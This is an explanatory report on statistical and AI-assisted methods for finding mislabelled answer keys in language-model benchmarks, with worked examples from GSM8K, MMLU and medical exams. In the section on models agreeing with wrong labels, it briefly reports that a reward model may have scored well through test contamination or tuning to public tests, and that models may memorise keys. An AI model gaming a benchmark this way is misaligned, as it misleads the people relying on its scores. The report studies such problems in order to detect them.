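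That is a precision of 86%, close to Yue and Vance's, although it is based on seven questions and includes ambiguous ones as successes. If the models had chosen at random among the nine options outside the key, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. According to the paper, such faults are exceptional, and the labelled answer is correct and unique in most cases. A reviewer who read all 160 questions would therefore probably have spent most of the time on sound ones.

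Near-total agreement is rare in that study partly because its 37 models from 2024 included many weak ones. Twelve strong models agree more often, which raises recall, but they can also share a mistake. For example, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13% to 22% of unanimous answers on medical exams disagreed with the answer key. Those figures include any cases where the key itself was wrong, so they don't measure how often the models were mistaken.

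*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats agreement among seven runs only as grounds for reviewing a label. The researchers checked three questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by hand. They found independent support for the label being wrong on only one, which was also the only one where all seven runs had agreed on another option.

### Seventy-three statistics questions

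A looser rule makes more sense on a small test, where reading a few extra questions takes little time. *Beyond Accuracy* used 15 models and 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The researchers took the questions that at most one model got right and checked them by hand against the original exam materials.

Both of the wrong keys they found were among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a 2011 high-school exam from the Arkansas Council of Teachers of Mathematics. One was for the question about sampling methods. The other was for a question about what kind of inference a study allowed. The key said the study supported neither of the types listed, but the corrected answer is that it supports an inference about the population.

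Two errors in 25 questions is 8% of that exam, so every model that answered both correctly scored 8 points below its true score. None of the flagged questions had wrong keys in a widely used 40-question introductory test or an eight-question doctoral exam. The paper does not report how many questions were flagged, so the flags' precision is unknown. Recall is also unknown, because nobody checked the keys that two or more models had matched.

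Yue and Vance's rule would have prevented some of the false alarms, because it requires models to agree on an alternative answer, so a single refusal keeps a question off the list. Models often declined to answer when a question depended on an image or on an earlier question, and the researchers scored every refusal or blank reply as wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 each gave no definite answer to nearly a quarter of the 73 questions.

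That rule might also have failed here because the models' overall accuracy ranged from 55% to 78%, so it would have been unusual for all 15 to find the right answer to a question with a wrong key. The researchers allowed one model to match the key, which left room for one unlucky guess, and ignored which other option the rest chose, which left room for many more. That was probably the better choice for 73 questions.

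### Corrections that add new faults

Dataset makers often rewrite questions as well as replacing wrong keys. MMLU-Pro re-annotated parts of MMLU and used language models to write extra options, raising the number from four to ten, which makes guessing harder. Gema and colleagues point out that errors from the original MMLU remained in MMLU-Pro.

The rewriting also introduced new errors. Land and Bikel describe a mathematics question whose correct answer, 209.1 metres, is option F of ten, but after the conversion the key pointed to B, 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, then reused the question with the wrong key. A judge must compare two replies, which give 198.7 and 202.7. Both are wrong, but the judge gets credit for preferring 198.7 because it matches the key.

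In another case, the original keyed answer to a virology question was that the virus triggers apoptosis, a cell's orderly self-destruction. One of the added options was that the cell explodes because the virus replicates so fast. Some viruses do burst the cells they infect, so this option, which was meant to be wrong, is also defensible.

Flagging only the questions where all twelve models reject the key works well for the first fault, since strong models should all calculate 209.1. It works much less well for the second. If eleven models choose the added option and one chooses apoptosis, the keyed answer, the question isn't flagged. If all twelve choose apoptosis, the scores show no sign of the flaw.

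Balepur and colleagues found the same problem when they checked MMLU-Pro with AI judges and a list of 19 rules for writing exam questions. The model-written options lowered accuracy, as intended, but some were implausible and others were also correct, so part of the added difficulty comes from faulty questions. The AI judge closest to the human annotators agreed with them on only 82% of individual rule checks (a kappa of 0.53), so an AI judge's judgments on single questions need confirmation. Balepur and colleagues recommend repeating the checks after every round of corrections.

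## Response patterns: questions that stronger models fail more often

A unanimity rule clears a question if any one of the twelve models matches the key, but it matters a good deal whether that model is the strongest or the weakest. Exam researchers have long looked at which test-takers get a question right. On a sound question, those who do well on the rest of the exam are more likely to be right than those who do badly. If the weaker test-takers do better, something is probably wrong with the question.

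The table gives invented results for six models on four questions. A 1 means that the model's answer matched the key.

| Model | Score on the rest of the test | Ordinary question | Hard question | Guessed question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
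| F | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with score | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.83 |

Two of the six models match the key on each of the last three questions, so a rule based on low scores can't distinguish these questions. The two best models match the key on the hard question, which suggests that its key is correct. Only the two weakest models match the key on the reversed question, so its key is worth checking.

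When every model misses a question, stronger models don't fail it more often than weaker ones, so unanimous failure is still the better sign of a label error.

### Correlations between questions

The bottom row of the table gives the item-total correlation, which measures how closely the results on one question follow the models' overall scores. It ranges from −1 to 1. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used it together with two statistics that compare questions with each other.

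The one they relied on most is the tetrachoric correlation. Its sign for any two questions depends on how many models got both right, both wrong, only the first right and only the second right. The correlation is positive if the first two counts multiplied together exceed the product of the last two, and negative if they fall below it. For the ordinary and the hard question above, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 0 = 0, so the correlation is positive. For the hard and the reversed question, they are 0 × 2 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so it is negative.

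Truong and colleagues turn the four counts into a correlation by assuming that each model has a hidden continuous score on each question and answers correctly when that score passes a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the hidden scores on two questions that would produce the observed counts. An ordinary correlation shrinks when nearly all models are right or nearly all are wrong, and using hidden scores avoids this. They then average each question's correlations with all the others and flag the questions with the lowest averages.

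These statistics assume that a single ability lies behind all the results. Anyone who sums up a model in one average score is making a similar assumption. Truong and colleagues show that if the total score really contains everything the answers can reveal about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Because σ always rises with θ, a stronger model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so a negative correlation can only be due to chance.

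Real tests mix several skills, so even a sound question can have a reversed pattern. Truong and colleagues work out that correlations stay positive as long as models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, and no skill makes a correct answer less likely. These conditions probably hold for most exam questions. They may fail for a question about poisons, for example, if the strongest models are also the most likely to refuse to answer.

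Most of the questions also need to be sound. In a simulation in an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues made about half of 200 questions favour weaker models. The tetrachoric correlation then identified the reversed questions no better than chance, presumably because the total score was no longer a good measure of ability. Few real tests are that bad, but experts found faults in 57 of 100 virology questions in MMLU, so ranking the models on virology alone would be risky.

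### Fifty flags on each of nine tests

Truong and colleagues first tried the statistics on GSM8K, which Vendrow and colleagues had corrected and republished as GSM8K-Platinum earlier in 2025. Truong's team counted a question as invalid if it was missing from GSM8K-Platinum or had a different answer there, which made 88 of the 997 questions invalid. The correlations found these faster than two simpler measures of how much the models disagreed. But after a good start, each correlation found invalid questions more slowly, and each missed some that the others caught.

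The list of 88 is incomplete. Vendrow and colleagues had also used disagreement between models to choose which questions to check, and they looked only for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. A psychologist who specialises in mathematics tests reviewed the 50 most suspect questions for Truong and colleagues and found 16 more invalid ones. The earlier draft gives 24, so the count seems to depend on how questions were flagged or on the reviewer's standard.

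The team then had the top 50 flags reviewed on nine tests.

| Test | Questions | Models | Share flagged | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 90 | 5% | psychologist |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 271 | 79 | 18% | psychologist |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 998 | 91 | 5% | two medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 79 | 20% | two medical professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 79 | 19% | two medical professionals |
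| ThaiExam (Thai school and finance exams) | 560 | 40 | 9% | native speaker |
| AIR-Bench (harmful requests) | 5,693 | 41 | 1% | one of the test's authors |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 91 | 10% | checked against public sources |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 565 | 79 | 9% | checked against public sources |

On the best of the nine tests, reviewers found a fault in 42 of the 50 flagged questions, a precision of 84%. Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports 84% for all nine tests, but the paper says "up to 84%". The nine results are hard to compare because 50 questions make up a fifth of the clinical-knowledge test but less than 1% of AIR-Bench, and precision usually falls as the flagged share grows.

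The 84% includes ambiguous questions and grader errors as well as wrong keys, so the precision for wrong labels alone is probably lower. Some keys are plainly wrong. One econometrics key defines a parsimonious model as one that includes too many variables. In a GSM8K question, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The key's answer is $7,400, which comes from subtracting $4,200 each year, but the usual reading is that the car loses 21% of its remaining value each year, which gives 20,000 × 0.79³, or about $9,861.

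Other verdicts depend on how strict the reviewer is. One question asks for the factors of 36 − 9x², and the key is 9(2 − x)(2 + x). The reviewer counted the key as wrong because two other options also multiply out to the same expression. Many teachers would defend the key because it is the only option that is fully factored. A ThaiExam question asks what a doctor should do when called to an emergency while the national anthem is playing, when people are expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to run back by a route where nobody can see. The reviewer thought it more ethical to run straight there and classed the question as ambiguous. On such a question, stronger models may fail more often only because their answers match the reviewer's values.

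Truong and colleagues describe no control sample, so it is unclear how many faults the same reviewers would have found in unflagged questions.

### Twenty-eight grader errors in a hundred questions

Truong and colleagues had the model o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and people checked its verdicts. About 30 were invalid, and 93% of those were grader errors, which leaves about one ambiguous question and one wrong key. If these questions are typical, a random draw of 50 would contain about 15 invalid ones. To improve on random selection, more than about 30% of flagged questions must therefore be invalid, rather than the 9% that GSM8K-Platinum implies.

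The grading program took the last number in a reply and compared it with the key as text. One question asks for the price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The key is 7. The program accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong, although the prices in the question have two decimals. It also failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00", and when a model ended its reply by repeating a number from the question, it graded that number instead of the model's answer.

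Errors like these can make stronger models fail more often on a question whose key is correct, if those models write out prices more carefully or explain their answers at greater length. A reviewer who reads only the question and the key would miss this. An AI judge probably helps most here, because it can read many replies cheaply and formatting mismatches are easy to confirm. Truong and colleagues put o1's precision at 98%. With only about 30 invalid questions to find, a single false alarm would have lowered precision to about 97%, so the 98% may be o1's overall accuracy.

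Such faults can greatly change model rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before the test was revised and second from the top afterwards.

### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Land and Bikel looked for the same reversed pattern with a more detailed model and much more data. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven datasets. Three (GPQA Diamond and versions of GSM8K and MATH) contain factual multiple-choice questions. The other four contain preference items, each with two or more replies to the same request and a label marking the best one.

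Their method comes from item response theory, the branch of exam research that describes each question by a curve. The curve gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item:

P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
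- a is the discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is.
- c is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the label. Pure guessing among four options gives 0.25.
- d is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label.

For example, with c = 0.25 and d = 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a chance of answering correctly of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%. The Rasch model is the special case with a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1.

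The ceiling, d, is the useful parameter for finding wrong labels. A strong enough model should nearly always match the label on a sound item, even a very difficult one, so d should be close to 1. If the item is mislabelled, better models should match the label less often, and d should be close to 0.

Ranking items by their estimated ceilings, which Land and Bikel did not do, works poorly. Most estimates are almost exactly 0 or 1, so there is little to rank. The fitting program can also return the wrong curve, as it did for one mislabelled item that got a ceiling of 0.73.

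They therefore fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that the curve can only rise with ability, and once with it fixed at 0, so that the curve can only fall. For each curve, they average the log of the probability it gave to each model's actual result. The flag score is the falling curve's average minus the rising curve's, so a positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

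For the reversed question in the first table, suppose the best falling curve gives the four strongest models a 10% chance of matching the key and the two weakest an 80% chance. The average is (4 × ln 0.9 + 2 × ln 0.8) / 6 = −0.145. A rising curve can do no better than a flat line at one third, which gives (4 × ln ⅔ + 2 × ln ⅓) / 6 = −0.637. The flag score is −0.145 + 0.637 = 0.492, so the question gets a flag. The hard question has the mirror-image pattern and would score −0.492.

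This requires good estimates of the models' abilities, which wrong labels could distort. Land and Bikel therefore first estimated the abilities from 16,300 items on which better models clearly did better, then kept these estimates fixed while fitting the two curves to every item. They left out 1,822 items, mostly because all the models gave the same answer. Of the remaining 19,164, 874 had a positive score.

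### Which flags do best

Land and Bikel compared the score with simpler ways of ranking the same items. The first column of figures leaves out items with no clear best answer, which they call subjective, and the second counts them as successes.

| Items ranked by | Wrong labels in the top 200 | Wrong or subjective labels in the top 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 95.0% | 81.0% |
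| Share of the ten strongest models that miss | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Correlation with the rest of the test | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| Estimated ceiling | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Share of all models that miss | 73.5% | 66.2% |
| Discrimination in a two-parameter model | 72.5% | 70.9% |

Ranking items by the share of all models that miss them is equivalent to ranking them by low average score, and it does clearly worse than most of the other methods. Counting misses by only the ten strongest models raises precision in the top 200 from 73.5% to 91.5%, which is most of the improvement. The two fitted curves add another 3.5 points, or about seven more wrong labels found in the top 200. For a team that has the models' results but no statistician, counting the ten best models' misses is probably good enough.

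Of the 18,290 unflagged items, 3%, or about 550, had wrong or subjective labels, compared with about 710 of the flagged items. Flagging therefore found only about 56% of the faulty labels. Its precision is still impressive, since under 7% of all items had wrong or subjective labels.

### GPT-5.4's verdicts and a check by hand

The main weakness of these figures is that they depend on an AI judge's verdicts. For each item, GPT-5.4 read arguments by up to three strong models that agreed with the label and up to three that preferred the leading alternative, then judged the label correct, wrong or subjective. GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, so it may share the mistakes that led to a flag. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without GPT-5.4's own answers, and the ranking hardly changed, but the other strong models may share GPT-5.4's biases.

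They also reviewed by hand every item with a score above 0.05, except those in GPQA. They concluded that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified many errors but had sometimes upheld a label when "subjective" would have been a better verdict. If so, the 81% may be slightly too low. However, both reviewers knew that every item they read had a high flag score, and they had no control sample.

In the mathematics sets, the hand check found simple faults. One GSM8K question says that two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the label is 150 and 240 isn't among the options. All 16 MATH items had two options that gave the same answer in different notation, so a model could choose a correct answer and still be marked wrong.

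Only 32 of the 874 flags came from the factual sets, though, while 596 (68%) came from RM-Bench, a set of preference items. RM-Bench contains several versions of each reply, so one bad label can appear many times. Some of its pairs match a short, accurate reply with a long, well-formatted one that contains a mistake, to test whether a model prefers style to accuracy. The label always favours the accurate reply.

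Land and Bikel often call these labels wrong because the short reply is too short to be useful. For example, one request is for a Java program that tests whether a number is a power of three. The reply labelled as better describes a trick in one sentence and contains no code. The other reply contains a complete and correct program, but its explanation calls the constant 3²⁰ when it is 3¹⁹. Most people who asked for a program would want the second reply, so Land and Bikel's objection is reasonable. But the label matches what RM-Bench's makers intended, and a reader who cares mainly about accuracy might keep it. Of the chat items that pair a short reply with a long one, 32% are flagged, and many of these look more like disagreements over the standard than labelling mistakes.

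The hand check also covered the 27 items on which every model except the reward models (which score replies rather than write them) had rejected the label. The curve method leaves these items out because they have no pattern. Land and Bikel judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other 5 subjective. This resembles the result for the twelve models on MMLU, although most of these 27 items also come from RM-Bench.

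### When strong models share a mistake

A very hard question can also produce a falling curve, even if its label is correct. Weak models guess and match the label about a quarter of the time. Stronger models may have learned enough to pick a plausible wrong option, and then they match the label less often than the weak models do.

Land and Bikel think this happened in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions whose wrong options are meant to be plausible. Six of its 165 questions were flagged. One is about which of four common problems in genomics most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The label lists two of them, and the leading alternative adds a third.

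Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms, but they assumed without checking that every GPQA label was right, because judging the questions takes an expert. One or two of the six labels may be wrong. They note that response data cannot distinguish a wrong label from a mistake the models share, so someone has to work through the question.

### How many models it takes

A reversed pattern shows up only with enough models of differing ability. Land and Bikel measured how precision falls when they keep fewer models across the same range of ability.

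| Models | Ten strongest models, top 100 | Curve method, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 89% | 98% |
| 57 | 88% | 97% |
| 29 | 86% | 90% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 75% | 71% |

With seven models, the curve method does worse than counting misses, probably because a curve with four parameters is hard to fit to seven results. (With fewer than ten models left, the middle column counts the misses of all of them.)

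Truong and colleagues likewise found on GSM8K that precision rose as they added more models, more developers, and larger and newer models. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Variety matters because ten versions of one model make much the same mistakes, so they provide little more information than one. Land and Bikel dropped models whose results were nearly the same as another's, but still think their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent ones.

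Old models are useful here as well as new ones. In the data that Truong and colleagues released, the model with the highest average score is an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the data, *Fantastic Bugs*. Today's models would do much better on these tests, but if they all answered nearly everything correctly, only the older models could provide a weaker group for comparison.

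Asking the same few models many times doesn't solve the problem. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used three different sets of six models. They ranked the models in each set by their scores on a test and collected 20 answers to each question from each model. They flagged a question if accuracy fell as the models' scores rose and the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level.

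| Test | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |

These shares are far too high for most of the flagged questions to have wrong labels. MMLU-Redux estimates that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have a fault of any kind. Even if the flags caught all of these, their precision would be at most about 24%. On GSM8K, the share flagged rises sevenfold from one set of models to another, although the questions are the same.

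The reversals are probably real, since 20 answers give a fair idea of how often a model gets a question right. But with only six models, a reversal may just mean that one of the stronger models is weak on that topic. With a hundred models, such weaknesses tend to cancel out. Hu and colleagues say that their flags guide a review and don't confirm that anything is wrong with a question.

### Models that agree with wrong labels

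Researchers can also use a list of probable label errors to check the models. A good model will match correct labels whether or not it has seen them, but it should match wrong ones much less often. A model that often matches wrong labels may have learned the labels themselves, as some ImageNet classifiers seem to have done.

Developers use reward models to train other models, and preference datasets exist largely to test reward models. Of the six reward models Land and Bikel studied, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B stood out on preference items with a clearly positive flag score. It agreed with the label on 78% of these items, while the others averaged 38%. It did not stand out on the factual questions.

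One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included some of the test items. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public preference data, and the test makers used some of the same kinds of sources. Another is that the developers chose training data or model versions that led to high scores on the public tests, in which case the model could have learned patterns in the tests without seeing the items. The training data for this version isn't public, so Land and Bikel could not check for overlap.

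A third explanation is that the model may have learned the same preference that the labels reflect. Most of the flagged labels come from RM-Bench, where the label often favours a short, accurate reply over a long, flawed one. A reward model with that preference would agree with many of these labels without having seen them. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a model may share a dataset's labelling rule for other reasons, and they treat high agreement as a reason to look at the training data. A cleaner test would use only labels that are wrong by any standard, such as the 150 apples, because no sensible preference would lead a model to agree with them.

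Exam researchers also use these curves to look for people whose answers don't fit their ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies this to safety tests, with curves fitted to 192 models and 5,255 items on harmful requests, needless refusals and truthfulness. The fitted curves can be used to identify models whose pattern of answers suggests cheating or carelessness.

Like the unanimity rule, the curve method misses wrong labels that the strongest models have memorised, so it is likely to work best on tests too new to be in the models' training data.

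## Medical exams: an AI auditor and a control sample

Wrong answer keys in medical exams are hard to flag and to confirm. Most of the questions have been online for years, so models may have learned some of the wrong keys, and it usually takes a doctor to tell whether a key is wrong. Because doctors' time is expensive, researchers have begun to use a language model for the first review.

### Eighteen doctors and 1,273 questions

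MedQA's test set contains 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab, Tu and colleagues had 18 US primary care physicians check every question to find out how many of the apparent mistakes by Med-Gemini, Google's medical model, were due to faults in the test.

At least three physicians rated each question. They first picked every option that seemed right and noted whether anything was missing, such as a figure or a lab result. They then saw the answer key and could change their answer. If a physician's final answer still left out the keyed option, that counted as a vote that the key was wrong. Each rating took 255 seconds on average, so three ratings of the whole test add up to about 270 hours.

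The researchers then repeatedly drew committees of three from each question's raters. When a rejection had to be unanimous, the committees rejected 7.4% of the questions on average: 3.8% for missing information, 2.9% for a wrong key and 0.7% because more than one option was right. With majority voting they rejected up to 20.9%, nearly three times as many. Because the researchers drew raters with replacement, a "unanimous" committee could be one physician counted three times.

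Seeing the key changed many of the physicians' answers, which overlapped by about 50% on average beforehand and by about 75% afterwards. The key probably reminded some physicians of something they had overlooked, but others may have deferred to it, in which case 2.9% is too low. The physicians also agreed less about whether the key was wrong on the questions that Med-Gemini missed, which are the ones that would be flagged for review. An individual physician sided with the majority 80.8% of the time on those questions, compared with 90.5% on the rest.

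The relabelling also gives a rough idea of how well a single model's misses would have flagged faulty questions. Med-Gemini scored 91.1%, so it missed about 113 questions. When Saab and colleagues removed the roughly 85 questions with missing information or wrong keys, its score rose only to 91.8%. This implies that about 16 of the 113 misses were on faulty questions, a precision of 14% and a recall of 19%. Med-Gemini gave the keyed answer on the other four-fifths of the faulty questions.

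### 612 questions for an AI auditor

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal used a much stricter signal. They gave 3,076 questions from four medical tests to twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers.

| Test | Content | Questions | All twelve right | All twelve wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exam | 1,273 | 668 | 12 |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | 1,000 | 395 | 48 |
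| PubMedQA | yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts | 500 | 286 | 42 |
| MedBullets | practice cases for US exams | 303 | 99 | 5 |
| Total | | 3,076 | 1,448 | 107 |

On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. Such agreement is less surprising when a question has fewer options. If twelve models all miss a four-option question and pick at random among the other three answers, eight or more will agree about 6% of the time. For the 42 questions from PubMedQA, which have only three options, the figure is 39%.

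Some of these questions are damaged, such as a MedMCQA question with garbled text in its options about the cusps of a milk tooth. Others depend on judgement. One PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage daily activities, is an adequate measure of stroke outcome on its own. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". On another, about predicting the success of fertility treatment, the key is "maybe", but all twelve answered "yes".

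Nananukul and Kejriwal had no clinicians to settle such cases, so they used Claude Opus 5.5 as an auditor. It judged the 107 questions, another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and a control sample of 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve models had solved. The three groups were shuffled together, and the auditor saw each question, its options and the key, but not which group the question came from or how any model had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every key that the auditor had faulted. A key counted as faulty only if this reviewer also rejected it.

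| | All twelve wrong | Leading models disagree | All twelve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 107 | 445 | 60 |
| Faulted by the auditor | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Fault stood | 65 (61%) | 60 (13%) | 0 |
| – wrong key | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| – outdated key | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| – another answer equally defensible | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| – ambiguous or flawed question | 24 | 39 | 0 |

Unanimous failure has a precision of 61% if every kind of fault counts. But the auditor and the reviewer considered only 19 of the 107 keys (18%) wrong or outdated. Most of the other faults are closer to disputed labels. Checking the questions on which the leading models disagreed turned up nearly as many faults, but it required reading four times as many questions, and only six of their keys were wrong or outdated.

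Agreement among models on another answer added less evidence of a fault than one might expect. The fault was upheld for 59 of the 94 questions where at least eight models agreed (63%), and for 6 of the other 13 (46%). With only 13 questions in the second group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the control sample adds

The two AI reviewers faulted none of the 60 control keys, so they did not find faults everywhere just because they were asked to look for them. Of all 612 questions, 20% had keys that were still judged faulty after review. If the reviewers had faulted keys at that rate regardless of the question, the chance of faulting none of the controls would have been about one in a million.

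However, the controls were all easy. Even the weakest of the twelve models had chosen the key, so the auditor would almost certainly choose it too and would not flag an error. On a hard question with a correct key, the auditor may make the same mistake as the other models, and its mistake would then look like a fault in the key. Questions that models miss tend to be harder. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collected 862 medical questions that fewer than half of its models had answered correctly. Four medical students rated a sample of these as needing more steps of reasoning than ordinary questions from the same tests.

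A better control sample would consist of hard questions whose keys doctors had confirmed. The 445 questions that divided the leading models partly serve this purpose. The auditor accepted 377 of their keys on first reading, so it does not reject the key to every hard question. It also accepted 39 of the 107 keys that all twelve models had rejected. This suggests that the auditor is somewhat independent of the other models, though it could see the key and may sometimes have deferred to it, as the physicians may have.

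Clinicians have not yet reviewed the faulted keys, so it is unknown how many of these verdicts are right. The second reviewer overturned only 11 of the auditor's 136 objections, which could mean that the objections were sound or that two AI reviewers with similar training saw the questions the same way. Clinical review matters even more for the 100 questions that the AI reviewers judged ambiguous or open to two defensible answers, since many exam questions ask for the "best" next step and a practising doctor may see a reason to prefer the keyed one. The only outside expert in the study was a veterinarian, who checked 50 grading decisions from a different experiment and noted two keys that looked wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the faulted questions, with both AI reviewers' reasoning, for clinicians to examine.

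The audit also can't show how many faulty keys it missed. Finding none in 60 controls is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5%, or some 70 of the 1,448 questions that every model solved. Another 1,076 questions were not in any of the three groups. They include any question on which the four leading models agreed on an answer other than the key but a weaker model matched the key, which often indicates a wrong label. On MedQA, only 12 questions were missed by all twelve models, whereas the physicians' committees unanimously rejected about 94. By the physicians' standard, failure by every model therefore identified at most 13% of the faulty questions.

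If the models memorised the answer keys, that may hide some of the remaining errors. The strongest model could reconstruct 27% of the questions from their options alone, but two AI raters judged that most of the reconstructions they checked could be inferred from the options and general medical knowledge. Given the first half of a question and the name of its dataset, the models completed the question almost word for word in only 10 of 2,160 attempts. This makes large-scale memorisation of the wording unlikely, though a model could still have learned an answer without the exact text.

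### Scores and ranking

Removing all 125 faulted questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Much of this gain is automatic, because all twelve models had missed the same 65 of these questions. Removing those 65 raises every score and can't change the models' ranking.

Only the other 60 questions could affect the ranking, and removing them broke just one tie. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had both scored 86.83%, but after the removal Flash led by 89.87% to 89.56%. The percentages imply that Pro had matched the key on 28 of the 60 questions and Flash on 19, so Pro lost more credit. Correcting the keys would have been a bigger change than removing the questions, because models would also have gained credit for answers that the old keys marked wrong.

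### Eight answers from one model

*Unanimously Wrong* examines a weaker form of agreement. A question-answering system collected eight candidate answers to each exam question and searched for evidence only if the answers differed. The paper studies the questions on which all eight answers agreed from the start.

| Test | Questions with immediate agreement | Agreed answer differs from the key |
|---|---|---|
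| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

All eight candidates came from the same small model, Qwen3-8B, which answered each question eight times with some randomness. Their agreement shows the model's confidence in its answer, but they aren't eight independent answers. If a misconception leads the model to choose one wrong option 95% of the time, all eight answers will be that option 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Models from different companies aren't fully independent either, but one may lack a misconception that another has.

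Qwen3-8B unanimously contradicted the key on 100 MedQA questions. Only 12 MedQA questions were missed by all twelve models in the audit, so for at least 88 of Qwen3-8B's 100, at least one of the twelve matched the key.

Some of the 100 answers may be right, since "wrong" in this study only means different from the key. The physicians' unanimous committees put MedQA's share of wrong keys at 2.9%, or about 37 questions. Even if all 37 were among the 100, the flags' precision would be only 37%. On MedXpertQA, where the system's accuracy was close to guessing, most of the unanimous answers that differ from the key are probably the model's mistakes.

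One of the study's experiments might help to sort such flags. The system retrieved documents that contradicted the model's unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Across the three easier tests, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had differed from the key, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had matched. The documents seem to have caused these changes, because on MedQA an instruction to play devil's advocate alone changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. If an answer that differs from the key doesn't change after the model sees the documents, the key is slightly more likely to be wrong. But at least 73.5% of the answers that differed from the key didn't change, so this check would remove few false alarms.

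### Keys that have gone out of date

A medical answer key that was correct when written can be wrong a few years later if the guidelines change. The two AI reviewers found only three outdated keys among the 612 questions, but they may have missed others, because models also learn from older medical texts and may agree with an outdated key.

Updating a model's knowledge can lower its score when the answer key is outdated. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on newer cancer guidance. On a set of lung-cancer questions with outdated keys, every updated model scored lower than its original version. To find outdated keys, reviewers could start with questions where a model's answer is marked correct before such training and incorrect afterwards.

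Whether a key is outdated depends on the date and country the question assumes. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy and checks that its keys are still up to date. The prompt names Australia but gives no date. One general practitioner wrote all the keys, and two other doctors have yet to review them. The leading models are so close that two wrong keys among the leader's correct answers would change the result, whereas removing 125 questions from the four older tests hardly changed the order of the models.

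### Doctors who reviewed a model's objections

Clinicians have reviewed labels that AI systems disputed in other medical datasets, with encouraging results. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), US radiologists reviewed disputed labels for chest X-ray reports. A text-processing program had produced the original labels, and the language model Med-PaLM 2 produced the alternatives. The Med-PaLM 2 label was right in 66% of the reviewed cases and the original label in 19%. The radiologists were unanimous on 77% of the labels. These results may not carry over to exams, because a doctor's answer key is probably harder to improve on than a program's labels.

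MedCalc-Bench tests how well models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. To produce its labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and simple programs calculated the scores. In a later review, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score five times without seeing the original label. They kept a new label when at least four runs agreed, or when three agreed and a fourth was very close. By this standard, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

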